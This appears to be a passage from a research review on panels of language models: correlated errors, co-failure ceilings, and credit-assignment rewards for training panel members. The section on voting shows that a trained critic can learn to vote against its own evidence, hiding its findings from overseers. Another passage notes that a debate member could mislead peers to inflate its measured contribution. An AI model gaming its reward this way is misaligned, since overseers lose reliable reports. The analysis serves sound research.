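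Models' forecasting errors are also highly correlated, but the correlation is hard to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

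Much of that correlation could come from the outcomes. Suppose two people forecast a series of coin flips, and each says 40% or 60% at random. Their forecasts are unbiased and independent, but their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, because both errors depend mostly on the same unpredictable flip. A stronger sign of a shared flaw is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

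### When every model is wrong

Some panels use a router or a cascade instead of voting. A router sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, and a cascade starts with a cheap model and moves to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that the co-failure rate $\beta$ limits all of these methods. If the panel's output is always one of its members' answers, its accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$. Its largest possible gain over its best member is that member's error rate minus $\beta$.

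Chen measured this ceiling with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Task | Models | Questions | Best model right | At least one right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 7.9% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 100% | 0% |

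In mathematics, a perfect router would gain 11.2 points over the best model. Chen tested four real routers with a smaller pool of 15 models and an easier mix of questions. The best router captured 9% of the gain possible in that test, and two did worse than always using the best model. The wording of a question seems to give little indication of which model will get it right.

The average pairwise correlation does not determine the ceiling. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of items, and every pair is wrong together on 4%, so every pairwise correlation is zero. In one panel that fits these numbers, all three judges are wrong together on 4% of items, and no two are ever wrong together without the third. The co-failure rate is then 4%. In another, each pair is wrong together on a different 4% of items, but all three are never wrong at once, so the co-failure rate is zero.

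A majority vote would be wrong on 4% of items in the first panel and 12% in the second. When the co-failure rate is low, at least one model usually has the right answer, but the majority can still be wrong.

Pairwise correlations understated how often all 67 models failed on the same problem. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of the mathematics problems, and one fitted to every pair's correlation predicted 2.3%. The actual rate was 5.2%. The gap was absent for pairs of models and widened as the pool grew, as one would expect if nearly every model fails on the same few problems. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 5.2% comes from only 17 problems.

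Answer format had a large effect on how often every model failed the same question. This never happened on the science questions in multiple-choice form. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them and asked for free answers, every model failed on 10 (12.7%). Guessing probably explains part of the difference, since in a large pool at least one model will usually guess correctly. A co-failure rate from a multiple-choice test is therefore a poor guide to how often a panel will fail together when it writes its own answers or looks for flaws. When a question has only two options, all models that get it wrong give the same wrong answer. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four models all gave the same wrong answer on 172 (5.7%) of 3,000 yes-or-no items about writing systems.

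### Where models catch different errors

Critics can gain more from a mixed panel than voters can, because one critic that finds a flaw may be enough. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in 24 research papers and had six models look for them with the same reviewing software. GPT-5.5 found the most, 71.6%, while the six models together found 83.3%.

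This result shows that the models catch some of each other's misses but also tend to miss the same errors. The weakest of the six models found 33.0% of the errors and the second-best found 68.1%. If the six had missed errors independently, all of them would have missed the same error less than 1% of the time, but this happened for 16.7% of the errors. Some of those may not have been real errors, since a manual check of 40 planted errors confirmed 33 and found 5 ambiguous.

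The 11.7-point gain also doesn't account for false alarms, which the benchmark could not count. When Nguyen and colleagues offered the software to the public, false alarms were the most common reason users voted comments down. The comparison didn't include six reviews by GPT-5.5 alone, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts rather than from different models.

In reviews of real papers, AI models repeated one another far more than people did. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. When the researchers paired each criticism by one AI reviewer with each criticism by another, about 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for human reviewers.

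The gap is probably smaller than those two figures suggest. Human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms and AI reviews 4.2, and longer lists produce many more pairs that don't match. The instructions also limited the AI reviewers to five points, which may have led them all to choose the most prominent ones.

However, 26% of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged about 82% of these correct. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about the same as the 26% that a second human raised. A panel of people and one model may therefore be more varied than a panel of three models.

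Mixing models can also make a vote more accurate if the models are about equally good. Chen compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The error correlation was 0.42 among the different models and 0.80 among the repeated answers. The mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and it did better in all 60 splits of the data. When the models were not matched for accuracy, a vote among three usually did worse than the best of them.

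### Why models fail together

Two models can share many errors because their errors are correlated or simply because each makes many errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two sources. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the rates at which two models accept false claims, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between those errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

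$$\text{shared error} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, the shared error is 4% + 5.8% = 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the shared error to 8.2%. Lowering each model's error rate to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%.

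The formula also helps interpret the 2025 findings, since it shows that better models can make more similar mistakes and still both be wrong on fewer items. If two models improve from 80% to 95% accuracy while their error correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of items that both get wrong falls from 10.4% to 3.1%. But the two models then have a larger fraction of their remaining errors in common, so checking one against the other catches a smaller fraction of them.

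#### Shared developers and base models

Choosing models from different families is the most common way to seek independent errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested it with 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for mixed pairs, but shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 and shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. One reason shared error didn't fall more is that some families contributed a single, less accurate model, which could appear only in mixed pairs. Without those families, mixed pairs still had little or no advantage.

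Other studies also find that a model's family matters, but not much. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim, Garg and colleagues found 7 points more agreement on errors between models from the same company, and 8 points more between models with the same base architecture. Among the nine judges, pairs from the same family had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. In the Colombian law test, models grouped by ability more than by developer, and there was no clear family effect on the Fermi questions.

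#### Items that are hard for everyone

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. Some hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested the idea by running 27 programs on a million test inputs. Students at two universities had written the programs separately from one specification, and each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

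The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Even so, Knight and Leveson found in a companion study that groups of three programs that voted failed about 19 times less often, on average, than single programs.

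Eckhardt and Lee had explained a year earlier why separate work does not guarantee independent failures, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input $x$. If two teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

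$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common. In the earlier jury, each judge errs on 10% of ordinary items and 90% of misleading ones, which make up one item in eight. Two judges are wrong together on 11% of items, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Nine such judges would all be wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with fewer than one in a million under independence.

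Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the argument to teams that use different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between how hard inputs are for one method and how hard they are for the other. If each method does well on the inputs where the other tends to fail, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than they would be if failures were independent. The positive correlations between model families suggest that current developers' methods do not differ in this way.

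Questions that are hard for language models are not always hard for people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured difficulty by disagreement among the human annotators. The panel was 22 points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of that shortfall. Goel and colleagues also found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions. Models may share weaknesses on questions that people find easy, and those questions would also count as difficult under $\theta$.

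Overlapping training data is an obvious possible cause of such weaknesses. Spiro lists it alongside similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture, but does not separate the effects of the three. An initial check by Goel and colleagues suggests that using a different architecture, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make errors more diverse. Comparing existing models cannot show how much each cause contributes, because the models differ in many ways at once. That would require training models from scratch and changing one cause at a time.

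Some joint failures come from the test itself. Of the five Colombian law questions every model missed, one relied on a document the models did not receive and another was ambiguous. Two had "both" or "none" as the right answer, options models tended to avoid.

### What shared errors leave to reward

If every member of a panel gets an item wrong, every subset of the panel gets it wrong too. Each member's leave-one-out contribution and Shapley value for that item are therefore zero, and no member earns the minority reward. Members can still earn a difference bonus, but only for being wrong in a different way from the others.

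Leave-one-out also gives no credit on questions that every model gets right. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on 5. Removing any one model could not have changed the vote's score on those 100 questions, which were about a third of the test.

A model's contribution can also be negative. In the panel of nine judges, removing any one of six members raised the majority's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, raised it by 1.3 points. Gemini was right on about two thirds of items, so if models were rewarded for standalone accuracy, its reward would have been high even though its votes made the panel slightly less accurate.

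An overseer who wants a panel whose models make different mistakes should select them by their measured errors, not by their developers. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair of models and the dataset, while choosing a different family changed the average by less than one percentage point. Measuring these errors requires test items with known answers that resemble the panel's real work.

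Choosing which models to combine can only exploit differences that already exist between them. In the benchmark of planted errors, an overseer could raise the share of errors caught from 71.6% to 83.3% by adding other models to GPT-5.5, but no combination of the six models would catch the remaining 16.7%. Some model would have to learn to catch those errors, and reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so only if it catches them at least occasionally during training.

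## Is rewarding a marginal contribution different from rewarding the whole group?

When a single objection is enough to reject an answer, a group reward gives critics A, B and C 10 points each, while a leave-one-out reward gives them 0, 0 and 2. The amounts differ, but both rewards give each critic the same incentives to change its behaviour.

### Why both rewards favour the same changes

Write $a_i$ for the output of member $i$, $a_{-i}$ for the outputs of all the others, and $G$ for the panel's score. The leave-one-out reward is

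$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_{-i}).$$

The second term is the score without member $i$, so it doesn't depend on what $i$ does. If $i$ switches to another output $a_i'$ and the others stay the same, that term drops out of the comparison:

$$D_i' - D_i = G(a_i', a_{-i}) - G(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

When a member changes what it does, its reward changes by exactly as much as the panel's score. If critic C stops catching flaw 10, for example, the score falls from 10 to 9 and C's contribution falls from 2 to 1. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* calls rewards aligned this way "factored". The same is true of any difference reward, which is the group's score minus a quantity the member cannot affect.

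Rewards that seem fair can lack this property. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. In one version, a night with $y$ visitors produced a total enjoyment of $y\,e^{-y/6}$, which is highest at six visitors. If the visitors share that total equally, each gets $e^{-y/6}$, so agents keep moving to emptier nights until every night has 24 visitors. Total enjoyment for the week is then about 3.1. The best possible total is about 13.2, with six visitors on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

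Under a leave-one-out reward, an agent on the crowded night has no reason to switch to a good night. Its presence on the crowded night makes almost no difference, but as a seventh visitor it would make the good night less enjoyable. In the simulations, agents with this reward reached the highest total enjoyment, agents with the group reward did worse, and agents that received an equal share of each night's enjoyment did worst.

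Alignment only covers changes by one member at a time, so it does not guarantee the best overall result. Suppose a majority must object, and no critic objects to a flawed answer. A single critic that starts objecting does not change the score, so neither reward encourages it to. The panel can therefore stay stuck, even though two critics objecting together would raise the score.

The score without a member must also be independent of that member. In a debate, deleting a member's messages but keeping the replies to them doesn't achieve this, because the replies still depend on what the member said. A member could then make its own contribution look larger by misleading the other members.

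### Why a leave-one-out reward can be easier to learn from

Suppose 100 critics each read a different document with one flaw, and each catches its flaw half the time. The group reward is the total number of flaws caught. One critic can change that total by 1, but chance variation in the other 99 critics' results typically moves it by about 5. The critic would need about 400 runs to measure the effect of its own choice to within roughly half a point. Its leave-one-out reward in a given run is 1 if it caught its flaw and 0 if it didn't.

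In further simulations of the bar, *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* found that the group reward worked adequately with few agents but got worse as their number grew, while leave-one-out rewards declined much less. Wolpert and Tumer compare the group reward to stock options, from which an employee of a small company learns more about the effect of their own work than an employee of a large one does.

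They also found that learning was sometimes faster when they compared an agent's choice with an average of the choices it could have made, instead of removing the agent. This difference reward is aligned for the same reason as leave-one-out, but it removes more of the noise.

A group reward can also credit members that did nothing useful. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" uses it to answer a mathematics problem. If the Solver would have been right anyway, a group reward of 1 reinforces whatever the Thinker wrote. The Thinker's leave-one-out reward is 0, because the Solver also scores 1 without the Thinker's reasoning.

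This kind of free-riding mostly adds noise. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo score leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, as long as the solo attempt doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote. Over enough runs, the undeserved rewards for useful and useless reasoning cancel out. The group reward makes idling harder to distinguish from helping, but it doesn't reward idling more.

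Subtracting the solo score reduces noise only if that score is a better baseline than zero. On problems the pair almost never solves, zero is already a good baseline, and subtracting the score of an occasional lucky solo answer adds noise.

The results were mixed. With one training algorithm, the leave-one-out reward beat the group reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for all four base models. On a smaller set of competition problems, scores were 10 to 15 points higher with the leave-one-out reward for three of the models and 12.5 points lower for the fourth. With another algorithm, one model scored 2.6 points lower on MATH500 with the leave-one-out reward. The leave-one-out runs also used extra computation to score the solo answers.

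### When the baseline cancels out

Li and colleagues' proof compares leave-one-out with a raw group reward, but common training algorithms already subtract a baseline. They run the system several times on the same question and subtract the average reward from each run's reward. The difference is called the run's advantage, and training makes outputs with positive advantages more likely.

Feng and colleagues show that the leave-one-out baseline then makes no difference. Let $R_j$ be the group's reward in run $j$ of $K$ runs on one question, and let $b$ be the average reward the partners would get on that question without the trained model. The advantage computed from leave-one-out rewards is

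$$A_j = (R_j - b) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}(R_l - b) = R_j - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}R_l.$$

Since $b$ is the same in every run, subtracting the average reward removes it. For example, suppose the group is right in three of four runs and the partners alone would be right half the time, so $b$ is 0.5. The group rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. The leave-one-out rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with an average of 0.25. Both sets of rewards give advantages of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75.

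An overseer can therefore train a model for its marginal contribution by using the group reward, with no need to run the panel without that model. This avoids doubling the number of runs. Feng and colleagues used this method in all their training experiments.

The partners in those experiments never changed, so $b$ stayed fixed. If separate partners were learning too, the same algebra would hold for any batch of runs collected between updates, but what the model could usefully add would keep changing. The equivalence can fail if the trained model also plays the role of some partners. Making those partners worse would lower the group's score without the trained member, which would raise that member's measured contribution but not the group reward.

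The cancellation also depends on using an average for $b$. In the example with 100 critics, the other 99 catch 49.5 flaws on average. Subtracting 49.5 from every run leaves all the noise from their luck, while subtracting the number they actually caught in each run removes it. A model can therefore still learn faster from a leave-one-out reward than from a group reward if the overseer computes the leave-one-out reward from the partners' outputs in the same run, which is possible when the votes are stored.

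*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about teams that pass messages. Removing an agent at some point in a conversation changes the credit of every message it might have written there by the same amount, so the messages keep their ranking and the agent can still learn which one was best. But the amount differs between agents and between points in the conversation, so it can distort comparisons between agents.

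They instead keep the agent and replace its message. They return to the same point, try several messages, let the rest of the team finish after each one, and compare the results. The comparison is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the system records everything that later agents depend on. In a team of two, rankings based on four reruns per message had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, so using only four reruns lost little accuracy. For a model trained to predict each message's value, the correlation was only 0.29.

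These comparisons matter more in long conversations, where one final reward may have to cover many decisions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the example of Kimi's Agent Swarm, whose runs can take up to 1,500 coordinated steps. For teams whose members act in a fixed order, *COSAC* (2026) uses the team's past runs to estimate each member's effect, including its influence on later members.

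### When members duplicate each other

Training depends on how a reward changes when a member changes. The size of the reward matters when an overseer uses it to choose members or pay their suppliers, and that size differs sharply between rewarding a marginal contribution and rewarding the whole group.

For training, the leave-one-out and group rewards are equivalent even for duplicates such as critics A and B. Under either one, a critic's reward stays the same if it alone stops catching flaws 1 to 4. If both critics are learning, both might lose this skill in the same update, and the panel would then miss four flaws. If only A loses it, B's leave-one-out contribution rises to 4, so B's reward would fall if it lost the skill too.

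Shapley values also credit A and B for what each would add to smaller panels in which only one of the two is present. Those panels never run, and rewarding contributions to them can favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose no critic catches an eleventh flaw, and a new critic D can learn to catch either that flaw or flaws 1 to 4. D would get a third of the credit for flaws 1 to 4, which the panel already catches. If all flaws count equally, that is more than the full credit for the eleventh.

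| What D learns to catch | Panel's score | D's leave-one-out contribution | D's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws 1 to 4, which A and B already catch | 10 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Flaw 11, which nobody else catches | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value rewards D more for repeating A and B than for adding the eleventh flaw, although only the eleventh flaw would improve the panel. The same problem arose when agents at the bar shared each night's enjoyment equally. The baseline also doesn't cancel here, because D's behaviour affects the score of every smaller panel that includes D. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains agents on Shapley-based credit and a shared reward for accuracy. If the group reward were added in D's case, D would earn more for the eleventh flaw as long as the Shapley value had less than three times the group reward's weight.

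#### Whether copying pays

Suppose one company supplies both A and B and collects the credit for both. With only A and C on the panel, A's Shapley value is 6. Adding B raises the company's total to 6.67, even though the panel still catches ten flaws. The extra 0.67 comes from C, whose share falls from 4 to 3.33.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this problem is general. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that a member never adds more to a larger panel than to a smaller one contained in it, and that an exact copy adds nothing once the original is present. Under those assumptions, copying never lowers the owner's total Shapley value, and with more copies the total approaches what the member would score alone, which is 8 for A.

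They compare this with other ways of dividing credit. The Banzhaf value averages a member's contribution over every possible set of other members, giving each set equal weight. Their own "Robust Shapley value" gives less weight to small sets, where a copy is most likely to appear useful. The table applies these rules to a company that supplies copies of A alongside one critic C.

| Reward | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | As copies multiply |
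|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward, paid for each copy | 10 | 20 | 30 | grows without limit |
| Shapley value | 6 | 6.67 | 7 | approaches 8 |
| Banzhaf value | 6 | 6 | 4.5 | approaches 0 |
| Robust Shapley value | 6 | 4 | 3 | approaches 0 |
| Leave-one-out contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Banzhaf, Robust Shapley and leave-one-out rules never make copying profitable in such cases, and the overseer doesn't need to identify the copies. Disguising the copies with slight changes gains little if the changes add little value. But the payments may no longer add up to the panel's score. With two copies, for example, the Robust Shapley values of all three critics add up to only 6.33 out of 10.

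A rule that discourages a company from copying its own model can also let a rival reduce the company's reward by copying that model. If a rival supplied B, the leave-one-out reward of A's owner would fall from 4 to 0, even though A would still catch the same flaws. Under the Shapley value, the owner's reward would fall from 6 to 3.33.

These guarantees do not extend to majority voting, where returns need not diminish. If both members of a two-critic panel must object, A and C together reject only the four answers they agree on, while C alone would reject six, so A's leave-one-out contribution is −2. Adding B, a copy of A, creates a majority that rejects eight answers. A and B then contribute 4 each, and the company's total rises from −2 to 8. The copy improves the panel's score, but it also gives the company control of the vote.

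### Why a member may vote against its own evidence

Both the group reward and the leave-one-out contribution encourage outputs that improve the panel's result, which are not always the member's honest judgment. When forecasts are averaged, a member may gain by exaggerating to offset another member's error. Voting can create a similar problem, even when every member's goal is a correct panel decision.

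Suppose half of all answers are flawed, and three critics, A, B and C, each judge an answer correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The panel rejects an answer if any critic objects, so B's vote affects the outcome only when A and C both pass the answer. B should therefore base its vote on what is likely to be true in those cases.

If A and C vote honestly, their two passes make the answer 16 times as likely to be sound as flawed. If B's own evidence points to a flaw, that divides the odds by 4, but the answer is still four times as likely to be sound, so B does better to pass it. B has even more reason to pass it if its evidence suggests the answer is sound, so B should pass every answer.

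| How the critics vote | Sound answers accepted | Flawed answers rejected | Panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three honestly | 51.2% | 99.2% | 75.2% |
| A and C honestly, B always passes | 64% | 96% | 80% |

When B ignores its own evidence, the panel's accuracy rises from 75.2% to 80%. B's leave-one-out contribution rises by the same 4.8 points, from −4.8 to 0, but its standalone accuracy falls from 80% to 50%. Training on either panel accuracy or leave-one-out contribution would favour passing more often, so B can learn this behaviour without reasoning about when its vote matters.

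The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that people vote according to their own evidence. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that this may not be in voters' interest, even when they all want the group to decide correctly. Such a voter should consider what evidence the others must have seen for the vote to be close.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, showed that this need not make the group's decisions worse. When all voters share a goal, the combination of voting strategies that gives the best result is stable, because no voter can improve on it alone. So if honest voting works well, some stable combination works at least as well. But voters may not find that combination, and it may include dishonest votes.

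Changing the aggregation rule can remove the conflict. Under a majority rule with these same critics, B is pivotal only when A and C disagree. Their votes then cancel out, so B should vote according to its own evidence. Honest voting is best, and the panel is right 89.6% of the time.

An overseer may still prefer the any-objection rule because missing a flaw is worse than rejecting a sound answer. In the example with three critics, B should object honestly only if missing a flaw is more than four times as bad. With nine independent critics, the other eight passes would be much stronger evidence that the answer is sound, so missing a flaw would have to be more than 16,384 times as bad. Correlated errors would make the passes weaker evidence and lower that figure.

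Votes trained on the group's result may therefore not show an overseer what each critic found. If B approves every answer, its approval gives no information about whether an answer is sound, even though the panel is more accurate when B never objects.

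## What happens when language models are chosen or trained for what they add?

Feng and colleagues tested whether the most accurate models also add the most to panels. If they do, an overseer could pick members from a leaderboard and train each one for its own accuracy. The study used five pools of three to eight models. One pool contained GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, and another contained four small models, including one specialised in mathematics and one in code. The researchers combined the models in each pool with twelve methods of three types. Routing methods send a question, or part of it, to one model. Agentic methods, such as cooperative debate, have the models exchange text. Training methods adjust the models themselves or a component that merges their answers. They compared each model's standalone score with its leave-one-out contribution on twelve datasets.

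Across five pools of models and three types of method, the two scores had no statistically significant relationship in 12 of the 15 settings, and their correlation was at most 0.29 in the other three. In the three pools of larger or more capable general-purpose models, the scores were not significantly related for any type of method.

Accuracy may still matter more than these correlations suggest. Each correlation mixes results from different datasets, so it partly compares easy tasks with hard ones instead of better models with worse ones. The tasks vary widely in difficulty. One model that Feng and colleagues used later scored 2% on ranking genes and 78% on questions about culture. Four of the twelve test sets also had fewer than 140 questions, so chance affects the leave-one-out contributions. Even so, a leaderboard seems to be a poor guide to which model's removal would most hurt a particular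 panel's performance.

The same study reports that panels gained 11.5 points on average from a member's presence. But that average uses the dataset and method with the largest gain for each pool and type of task, so a typical panel would gain less.

### Choosing members by accuracy, difference or fit

Some panels use another language model as their aggregation rule. This summariser reads the members' answers and reasoning, then writes the final answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, compared ways of choosing which candidates' responses the summariser reads. They had 40 candidates, made from eight models with five prompts each, and most of the methods chose five. The researchers made each choice using 400 questions with known answers and tested it on other questions.

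| What the summariser read | Competition mathematics | Causal reasoning | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five prompts of the most accurate model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| The five most accurate candidates | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| The most accurate candidate, then those that differed most | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| The best prompt for each model | 58.0% | 75.7% | 73.7% |
| Candidates added one at a time for what they contributed | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
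| All 40 candidates | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

Choosing by accuracy failed badly in mathematics, while choosing by difference gave the lowest scores in the table on the other two datasets. Zhang and colleagues explain both failures by counting how many of the five answers were correct. Five answers from one model tended to be all correct or all wrong, while answers chosen for their differences tended to split, with two or three correct. A summariser that can recognise a correct answer when only one or two candidates give it doesn't need five correct answers to the same question. But if it needs a clear majority, an even split wastes the correct answers, as it does in a vote.

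With the method in the table's fifth row, the overseer doesn't have to guess which case applies. The method starts with an empty panel and repeatedly adds the model that, with its best prompt, most raises the summariser's accuracy given the members already chosen. It came first or second in five of six tests, which covered the three datasets with and without the strongest model. It took 16,000 summariser calls, while estimating Shapley values took 64,000 and gave worse panels on the mathematics questions, the only ones where the researchers tried it. The Shapley estimates may have suffered from averaging over smaller panels, since the overseer only wanted to use a panel of five.

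Selection did not always beat using all the candidates. In mathematics, the summariser did slightly better with all 40, although they cost more to run. The researchers used older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and turned off step-by-step reasoning, so results may differ with newer models.

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an extreme case in which the best members look useless. The summariser's own guess on a yes-or-no question is right whenever two candidates agree and wrong whenever they disagree. Each candidate alone does no better than a coin flip, and the two rarely disagree, so they look both inaccurate and redundant. But a summariser that knows the pattern can answer every question correctly by reversing its guess when they disagree. Two other candidates, each right 80% of the time with independent errors, are more accurate and less alike, but with them the summariser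 is right at most 90% of the time.

#### Sampling one strong model instead

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) argues against mixing models. Its method, Self-MoA, takes several answers from the single best model and gives them to a summariser. This could beat a mixture of different models, because weaker models lower the quality of the answers the summariser reads.

Zhang and colleagues compared five prompts of the best model with one prompt of each model in the pool. Using only the best model gave higher accuracy on causal reasoning (78.6% against 75.7%), but slightly lower accuracy on MMLU-Pro and 23 points lower in mathematics. Chen's experiments suggested that mixing models works when they are about equally accurate. Zhang's mathematics result shows that it can also work when they are not, because one model in the pool was clearly stronger and five answers from it still did much worse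 than the mixture.

#### What counts as the gain from mixing

The value of an extra member also depends on what an overseer compares the panel with. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, Kim (2026) gave one aggregator, GPT-5.6 Luna, four kinds of input on 200 questions that each require several facts. The study used two panels of three models, one weaker and one stronger.

| What the aggregator saw | Weaker panel | Stronger panel |
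|---|---|---|
| No other answers | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One member's answer | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One member's answer, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three members' answers | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The weaker panel made the aggregator 5.0 points less accurate than it was alone, and the stronger panel made it 15.5 points more accurate, a difference of 20.5 points. The stronger models also had a limit of 65,536 tokens (pieces of text) instead of 1,024, which gave them far more room to reason, so the choice of models may not explain all of the improvement.

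For the weaker panel, whether mixing helped depends on the baseline. The aggregator was 2.7 points more accurate with three members' answers than with one answer repeated three times, but 3.7 points less accurate than with one answer shown once. Repetition lowered accuracy, perhaps because it made wrong answers look better supported. Using only the repeated answer as the baseline would make the extra members appear to help, even though the aggregator did better with one answer shown once, and better still with none.

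Members can also lose information before it reaches the aggregator. In another of Kim's tests, a single model wrote three answers, each from a different part of the evidence. An aggregator that read only those answers was right on 47.2% of questions, while one that read all the evidence was right on 65.6%. On a second dataset, the aggregator was right on 91.0% of questions with the evidence alone and 80.7% when it also saw the three answers. An overseer who measures only each member's contribution to the panel could miss that the aggregator would do better without the panel.

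### Training one model for the group's result

Besides comparing existing models, Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B to work with three larger partners: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Because the partners never changed, rewarding the group gave the same training signal as rewarding the model's leave-one-out contribution.

The researchers used three protocols:

- In LLM-Blender, every model writes an answer, a ranker orders the answers, and a "fuser" merges the best ones.
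- In Multiagent Debate, the models hold a cooperative debate.
- In SLM-MUX, several models answer each question more than once, and the system bases its final answer on those outputs.

Five of the eight tasks had fixed answers, in areas such as science and mathematics. The other three were writing faster code for graphics processors, designing drug molecules, and ranking genes against the results of real experiments. In each training step, the panel attempted eight questions eight times each. If the model contributed several times in one attempt, every contribution received the same reward.

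Feng and colleagues compared this with four alternatives. Two used common training algorithms, GRPO and DAPO, to reward the model for its own accuracy. The third only described the panel in the model's instructions, and the fourth trained the model to imitate its own outputs from successful panel runs. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| How the model was prepared | Panel: LLM-Blender | Panel: debate | Panel: SLM-MUX | Model alone |
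|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 48.4 |
| Own accuracy, GRPO | 58.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 52.6 |
| Own accuracy, DAPO | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| Instructions only | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Imitating successful runs | 57.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 | 52.4 |
| Group reward | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 52.3 to 54.7 |

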